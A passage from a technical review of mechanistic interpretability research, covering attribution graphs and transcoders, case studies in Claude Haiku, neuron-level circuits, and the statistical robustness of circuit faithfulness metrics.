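where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ fixes what those features write to layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

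Substituting the predicted outputs for the real ones gives a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To match the original model more closely on a particular prompt, they freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original model's run. They also add an *error term* at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, but this match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way, because these changes guarantee it.

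Freezing these values makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a connection weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Here is an invented example for a feature that stands for Texas:

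| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Airport" feature | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Error term | | | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to 2.8. If this is above the feature's threshold, the feature is active with that value. We can interpret every row except the last, because it is an error term, which has no label and no inputs of its own.

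An *attribution graph* contains all such contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the contributions and convert each one into a share of its target's total input. In the example, "Dallas" provides 2.0 of the Texas feature's total input of 3.2, or 62.5%. If the Texas feature provides 40% of the input to a feature that raises the logit of "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through the Texas feature to that feature has a strength of 0.625 × 0.4 = 25%. A feature's influence on the output is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Pruning keeps the features responsible for roughly 80% of the influence and typically removes nine out of ten features.

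Hundreds of features can still remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand. For instance, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three different features respond to "Digital", in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method good enough.

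The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by intervening on that model. They usually set a group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. They suspect this is because each group captures only part of the mechanism. They also hold attention fixed during most of these tests, which nearly guarantees that one feature's direct effect on the next will agree with the graph. The effects further along, especially on the model's output, are the informative results.

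### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, since the two names often occur together.

In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital", which raises the logits of capital cities. Both paths lead to features that raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it partly supports both explanations.

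When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became less active, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model no longer answered with a capital.

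The most convincing test changes only the state the model infers as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. In the original Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Memorising the pair Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer. Similar swaps to places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed stronger activations.

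This is good evidence that, on this prompt, the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. It doesn't show how often Haiku answers two-step questions this way, because the researchers report no success rate over many such questions.

### Planning a rhyme

Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because the model writes one token at a time, it could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, which is what Lindsey and colleagues expected to find.

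The "rabbit" features also seemed to affect the words before the end of the line. The graph for "like" contains a path from these features through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. Adding a feature for "green" at the line break could make the model end the line with "green", but adding it at other tokens had no effect.

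To test how general this was, they took a random sample of 25 poems and tried to make the second line end in "rabbit" or "green". The model used the intended word 70% of the time and usually wrote a plausible line leading up to it. For a poem that began "There once was a bot named Claude", it wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". One of the listed successes ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

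The 70% measures how often an inserted plan works, not how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at. Haiku might not always plan ahead, or the transcoder might lack features for some planned words.

### Recognising a known name

When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "basketball". When someone asks the same about Michael Batkin, who is not a known athlete, it replies that it can't find a record of him.

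The model appears to refuse to answer by default. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that activate whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation with an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A famous name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply.

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing these features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model respond with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make it refuse to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

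The account explains one real mistake. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, even though the model couldn't correctly name any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The model therefore seems to use familiarity with a name as an imperfect proxy for knowing the fact. This is one of the few explanations of an error in a model of this size, although it covers a single example.

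Attribution graphs alone would not have revealed the mechanism, because they show only active features. On the Jordan prompt, the important fact is that the "can't answer" features are inactive or weak. Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing the two prompts, much as researchers do in activation patching.

They also looked at refusals of harmful requests. The single refusal direction described earlier does not explain how a model recognises harm. In Haiku, features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, feed into more general "harmful request" features, which are active mostly in conversations with an assistant. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connected them to refusal. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen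 loosely grouped features were consistently influential, so the mechanism may be more complicated than one direction.

### How often the method works

These examples were chosen because they worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to measure precisely. Even for the successful prompts, they describe only a small fraction of the mechanism. Still, they give a rough failure rate, which the studies of heads and layers in the last section don't.

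Error terms are one reason tracing fails. In Haiku, the transcoder's predictions have an average normalised error of 21.7%. The researchers could still often find an interesting path on ordinary prompts. But when a prompt requested malicious software in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every important node at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could see that refusal features were active but couldn't trace why.

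Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder therefore makes it harder to find a mechanism that holds for many prompts, even though it captures more of the computation.

### Adding attention back

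A more basic problem is that, because attention is frozen, the graph shows what the heads carried from one position to another but not why they attended there. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph from 2025 shows only that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. The older work on induction heads explained more. On multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly shows that the answer "B" came from the token "B", but not how the model identified the right option.

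Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored part of what was missing. Before the step that turns them into weights, a head's attention scores come from comparing the residual stream at two positions. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

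The stream at the attending position is $x_q$, with feature directions $u_i$ and activations $a_i$. The stream at the position it might attend to is $x_k$, with feature directions $v_j$ and activations $b_j$. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Bias and error terms account for the remainder. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contributed most to the head's attention.

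In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads at the first "Sally" match features for first names with features for titles like "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copy over the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. This resembles the two-step induction mechanism but relies partly on meaning. Kamath and colleagues did not study the role of position.

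They then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the relevant heads' input at "Sally". The model stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads to get this effect, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the others. This suggests that other heads normally compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

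For the multiple-choice question, which asked what year the Second World War ended, they found "correct answer" features on the right option, 1945. The heads that fetch the letter attend to these features, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one changed the model's answer as this mechanism predicts. The graph suggests that the features depend partly on other features that link 1945 to the end of the war. This begins to fill a gap in the Chinchilla study, which explained how the model finds the right option's letter but not how it identifies the option.

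The method has two main limitations. First, positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why it attended to one may require knowing why it ignored the others, which researchers still have to investigate by hand. Second, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer so that they could separate the contributions of individual heads. This change makes the effects that pass through MLP layers nonlinear, and explanations of those effects may hold only for the prompt being studied.

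### Deciding when to break a line

The most complete of these explanations covers how a language model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails or scanned court rulings. In such text, a line ends before the first word that won't fit. Because the model receives tokens rather than letters, it has to estimate how many characters the line already has, how wide the document's lines are and how long the next word is.

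In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding the next word, "aluminum", with its space and full stop would bring the line to 52, so the model breaks the line.

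They first tried to find the mechanism with patching and probes, which are simple readouts trained on a model's activations, and made little progress. They later realised that they had been looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. An attribution graph pointed them to the right ones, and the mechanism they then worked out has four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each roughly counts tokens, multiplies by an average length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.
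2. Similar heads record the width of the previous line at its line break.
3. *Boundary heads* compare the two, and attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.
4. Late in the model, features combine the space remaining with the length of the next word and raise the logit of a line break if the word won't fit.

Ten features represent the character count, each active over a different range; two neighbouring features, for example, cover 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count, the averages formed a twisting curve that lies mostly in six dimensions and partly resembles the helix for numbers in GPT-J. The query and key matrices of a boundary head rotate this curve relative to the matching curve for line width, so each count aligns with a slightly larger width. This lets the same head detect the end of a line at any width.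 One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

To test the account, the researchers removed the six dimensions that hold the character count. This made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed only those dimensions to give the end of the "aluminum" prompt a different count, which was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Near the end of the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place with a line break above one without 91% of the time.

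This explanation is unusually detailed for a model of Haiku's size, though Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It also shows a drawback of describing everything in features. Ten features and their many connections turned out to be pieces of one curve, which is simpler to describe. But the researchers could only fit the curve because they knew to look for the character count, and nobody has an equivalent quantity for most of what a chat assistant does.

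### Does the replacement explain the original?

Every attribution graph describes a replacement model, which can match the original model's outputs while computing them differently. Suppose one sentence appears thousands of times in a transcoder's training data. The transcoder could use a single feature to reproduce the MLP outputs for the whole sentence, while the original model computes them from the separate words. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different computation, and would then fail on unusual inputs.

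Cross-layer transcoders have a more specific problem, because their training favours short explanations. The penalty for an active feature is proportional to

$$\tanh(c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a)$$

where $a$ is its activation, $\lVert W \rVert$ is the overall size of what it writes to all layers, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a signal has to appear in the outputs of four layers. Four separate features, each with $c\lVert W \rVert a = 0.5$, cost 4 × 0.46 = 1.85 in total. One feature that writes the same amount to all four layers has twice the overall size, since sizes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, and it costs only 0.76. The transcoder therefore does better by using one early feature, even if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer. The same saving is available when the middle layers compute something new, provided that the early feature is enough to predict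 the later output.

Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The layer-by-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthening each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

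We therefore can't tell from the graph whether the direct connection from Dallas to Austin is a real shortcut in Haiku or whether the transcoder created it by skipping a step. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because replacing Texas with California changed the original model's answer.

Broader tests give mixed results. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. They also made the same interventions in a local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew substantially over several layers. Larger dictionaries reproduced the activations better but were, if anything, slightly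 worse on this test, so making transcoders bigger may not solve the problem. Separate transcoders for each layer scored broadly the same, so skipping layers can't be the only cause.

A graph with a successful intervention is much better evidence than a graph alone, but the interventions so far are quite coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A graph gives far more precise predictions about how every feature affects every other, and most of these remain untested.

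### Tracing the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid the problem by not training a substitute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to individual MLP neurons, which researchers had mostly set aside because so many respond to unrelated things. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons for two reasons.

Earlier comparisons wrongly treated each entry of an MLP layer's output as a neuron. There is no particular reason for a single entry to have a meaning of its own. There is more reason to expect this of the activations before the layer's second matrix, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Circuits made from these activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from output entries.

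The usual way of scoring neurons was also noisy. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which scores a neuron by

$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in its activation between two contrasting prompts and the derivative estimates how much the logit difference $m$ changes with that activation. To calculate the derivative, RelP freezes the model's nonlinear parts at their values for the prompt, much as attribution graphs do. But it requires no training, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

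One study's main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", despite the noun in between. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing their activations with averages removed almost all of it. For circuits of the same size, neurons did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

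A repeat of the Dallas study in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B found small sets of neurons that handled particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these neurons altered the answer. Two different methods have now found an intermediate step in two different models, which makes it less likely that the step in Haiku is an artefact of the transcoder.

This doesn't settle whether neurons or transcoder features are the better unit. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons harder to interpret than transcoder features, even after removing weak activations, while Arora and colleagues mainly measured how few neurons a circuit needs. A circuit of 200 neurons can be an accurate list of what matters and still be hard to understand if each neuron also does unrelated things. Whether similar prompts use the same neurons is a separate question. But neurons have a clear advantage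 for someone who wants to know what the unmodified model does, because they are part of that model.

### Open models and automatic labels

Dunefsky and colleagues had traced features with transcoders before Anthropic's study. Cross-layer transcoders, however, take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours. Shared tools have made the work easier for others to take up. One is *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building attribution graphs.

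Others use simpler transcoders that each cover one layer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in attribution graphs that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. It relies on the idea that a faulty computation leaves a recognisable shape in the graph, and doesn't identify the circuits involved.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in models of four sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Its replacement for the smallest model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the 50% for Anthropic's research model, because the two tests used different prompts and Anthropic's left out easy tokens. The study uses the 98.7% figure to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason one kind of circuit is missing from the smallest model. That conclusion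 seems too strong, because a replacement can match the original's output and still compute it differently.

People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers often ask a language model to describe each one from text that activates it. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable, but even those were sometimes wrong. They took one feature in Haiku to mean "the sum ends in 5", based on examples of ordinary text. When they plotted its activity over all two-digit additions, they found that it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

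Few features can be checked this completely. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extends the line-break study to open models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts the breaks. It also checks automatic descriptions of features that track position in a line, and reports cases where the descriptions fail. Features like these are probably hard to label from examples, because the passages that activate them may share only their position in the line.

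## How well circuits hold up when tested

Researchers usually test a circuit on the same kind of prompt they used to find it. Wang and colleagues did more than most, testing separately for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and their circuit still had gaps. Others have since tried harder tests, checking whether circuits carry over to reworded prompts, comparing them with random pieces of the model, and applying the same methods to networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

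### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, which is too slow for comparing many tasks. Activation patching also needs a separate run of the model for each connection it tests. GPT-2 small has about ten thousand connections to test, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million.

*Edge attribution patching* estimates the effect of patching every connection at once. Its score for a connection has the same form as the one that Arora and colleagues used for neurons:

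$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the value that the connection carries and $m$ is usually the logit difference. The product is a straight-line estimate of what patching would do.

The estimate is poor when the derivative isn't constant. Suppose $m$ equals $a$ until $a$ reaches 1, then stays at 1, and that $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower $m$ from 1 to 0. But at $a = 3$ the derivative is 0, so the connection scores 0 and looks irrelevant. A version with *integrated gradients*, EAP-IG, averages the derivative over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. At $a = 0.5$, 1.5 and 2.5, the derivatives are 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in $a$, −3, gives a score of −1, which is the true effect.

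Researchers then average each connection's score over all the prompts for a task. They keep the highest-scoring connections, typically the smallest set that reaches about 80% faithfulness. This always produces one circuit per set of prompts, even if the model handles some of the prompts differently.

### Do circuits recur, and do they belong to one task?

Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to check two properties that a faithfulness score doesn't measure. A circuit is *consistent* if mostly the same parts appear across examples of a task. It is *specific* if it differs from the circuits for other tasks. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions.

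For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy lost when they removed the task's own circuit with the accuracy lost when they removed each of the other five tasks' circuits. They ran these tests on five models, using both EAP-IG and RelP, the scoring method Arora and colleagues used.

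| Parts | Method | Median share that recurs | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers do well on the usual tests. The same parts keep appearing, and for every task except Boolean logic, removing them clearly did more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same type. But with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own.

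The circuits overlap too much to be specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Much of this overlap consists of MLP layers, which made up more than 93% of the circuits in both Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, and a circuit with 10% of the model's parts has about 23, so circuits made almost entirely of MLP layers would almost inevitably overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

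Circuits built from individual neurons rather than larger parts were much more specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. This complicates Arora and colleagues' finding that about 200 neurons can account for subject-verb agreement, because small circuits for other tasks may still vary between prompts.

The 3.9% figure may understate how consistent neurons are. A tenth of the neurons in these models is roughly 23,000 to 35,000, and most of those probably contribute very little to any one answer. 3.9% of that is still around a thousand neurons. Removing the neurons that did recur had a larger effect, relative to a random control, than removing the circuits of heads and MLP layers, except for indirect objects, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Some tasks may have a small, stable set of neurons, along with others that happen to score well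 on a particular prompt. But Li and Subramani found low reuse even when they kept only the top 1%.

In Gemma 2 2B, building circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons didn't solve the problem either. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary.

They also found that EAP-IG and RelP often produce different circuits for the same task and model. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. So we could predict a circuit's contents better from the method that produced it than from the task. Both methods show the general pattern in the table, so that pattern is more reliable than any single circuit.

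It's also possible that models do use the same parts for many tasks. Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for identifying indirect objects and for a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium, and took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani show that even unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions have overlapping circuits, so overlap alone is weak evidence for a shared algorithm. General-purpose parts are worth explaining, but explaining them doesn't show how a model does addition in particular.

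### One circuit, several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues found that a single circuit can combine two mechanisms and still score well on both. In one experiment, they mixed addition problems with the box task. They measured faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with the whole circuit ablated.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
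|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found for addition and for the box task each fail on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for them. Yet a single circuit found using mixed prompts scored at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its connections, 55% came only from the box circuit, 15% only from the addition circuit and 28% from both. The two high scores alone could therefore give the impression that the model has a single mechanism for both tasks.

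A researcher writing prompts for a single task could easily include some that the model handles with different mechanisms, without noticing. To see how common this is, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the complexity, grammar or subject matter. For example, in the indirect-object task they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another version than that version's own circuit did, by more than chance would explain.

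| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three quarters of the 136 pairs come from the box task, so the totals are not a good estimate for tasks in general. Repeated sequences transferred every time, which fits the earlier evidence that induction heads work on almost any text.

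The earlier list example shows how large the failures can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that item and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If the full model's logit difference were 5 in both cases, and 0 with the circuit ablated, the circuit would reach 4.65 for the first item but only 1.35 for the eighth. A researcher who asked only about first items would conclude that the circuit explained the box task very well. The circuits changed gradually across positions, with overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76 between neighbouring positions, compared with 0.41 between the first and eighth.

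When only one circuit transfers, it might contain the other version's whole mechanism and something extra, or the two versions might use different mechanisms that share some parts. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Comparing the circuits' structure alone wouldn't have revealed most of this, because the median overlap was almost the same for pairs with one-way transfer (0.55) and two-way transfer (0.54).

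Rai and colleagues propose a method that lists the connections that matter for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar lists, and finds one circuit per cluster. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method also separated the versions in all seven pairs where neither version's circuit had transferred to the other, although they set the number of clusters in advance for these smaller tests. The resulting circuits clearly covered different versions in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random.

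On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so it seems to find large differences between mechanisms but not subtle ones. Clustering also relies on the kind of attribution scores that differ greatly between EAP-IG and RelP.

Another approach makes circuit discovery depend less on the wording of the prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find circuits without corrupted prompts, which removes one arbitrary choice. They compute how the model's error on a task would change with each of its weights, average this over several paraphrases of each prompt, and look for the directions that remain strong across prompts. They report that in GPT-2 small, the ten top-ranked heads for identifying indirect objects all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. But they still used corrupted activations to score the circuits, and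 they tested only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Averaging over prompts could also hide different mechanisms, as it does in the usual method.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

All of these comparisons rely on faithfulness scores, which can change a great deal with the details of the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that a researcher has to make:

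- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole parts, connections or complete paths
- what value to put in place of the original
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to start from a clean prompt and corrupt it, or from a corrupted prompt and restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies that it compares made the same six choices.

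The indirect-object circuit's score of 87% came from ablating whole heads at particular tokens. When the researchers instead ablated connections at those tokens, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because ablating connections is closer to testing what Wang and colleagues claimed. Ablating at every token lowered the score, while using more sentences to calculate the average for mean ablation raised it.

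A circuit's score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. If we average first, both come to 2.25 and the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. On individual prompts, the circuit's logit difference was often far from the model's. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

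Circuits made of learned features can have even stranger scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies how models process temporarily ambiguous sentences. One circuit in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48, while one in a Gemma model had 0.07. Adding features moved the scores towards 1, but slowly and unevenly, so a score like 0.07 may mean only that the researchers kept too few features.

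"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust" recommends choosing the ablation to suit the question and describing it precisely. To find out why GPT-2 small predicts a name at all, a researcher should use zero ablation, because it removes the information that the sentence calls for a name. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so it suits the narrower question of how the model picks between two names. On this view, different ablations can give different scores without contradiction, because they test different things. But this approach doesn't resolve the variation between prompts, which is a problem even with a single kind of ablation.

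### Comparing circuits with random ones

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what a random circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. They began with three strict ones:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. The test allows a margin of 10 percentage points either side of 50%.
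- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the performance of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections from random paths that the researchers add to it.

One study tested two circuits that researchers had built into networks on purpose and four that they had discovered. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

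| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (toy model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (toy model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from an ordinary pretrained model, the year circuit and the indirect-object circuit, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the year circuit and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful.

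These tests are very strict, though, and a roughly correct circuit can fail them. In an easier test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with random ones of different sizes. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their faithfulness isn't only due to including a large part of the model.

The failures could also be partly due to differences in the ablation method. Shi and colleagues replaced the values of individual connections with values from altered prompts, while Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads with averages. This explanation is weaker for the year circuit, because Hanna and colleagues had tested it in much the same way as Shi and colleagues did.

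Puzzlingly, ablating either GPT-2 circuit with values from altered prompts did more damage than ablating the entire model the same way. This did not happen with zero ablation. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore an unreliable guide to its quality, at least when the replacement values come from altered prompts.

### Circuits with known answers

The built-in circuits came from Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a small transformer. Researchers can use such networks to check whether a discovery method finds the circuit that was built in.

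The right circuit isn't always obvious. One Tracr network calculates, at each point in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head needs each token's position, which it gets through a connection from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. But zero ablation erases the positions and breaks the network, which makes the connection seem essential.

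An earlier comparison counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but used discovery methods that substitute values from other prompts, and these methods seemed to make mistakes. "Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust" used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuits and to search for them, and all three methods it tested found the circuits perfectly in two Tracr networks.

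Explaining a circuit requires saying what its parts do, as well as locating them. Khan and colleagues tested whether AI agents could describe the parts of the 84 circuits mentioned earlier. These circuits come from InterpBench, a collection of Tracr networks retrained so that their weights look more natural while the circuits stay the same. The researchers told each agent which parts made up the circuit and gave it example inputs and outputs. The agent then observed each part, proposed a role for it, and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening on the network.

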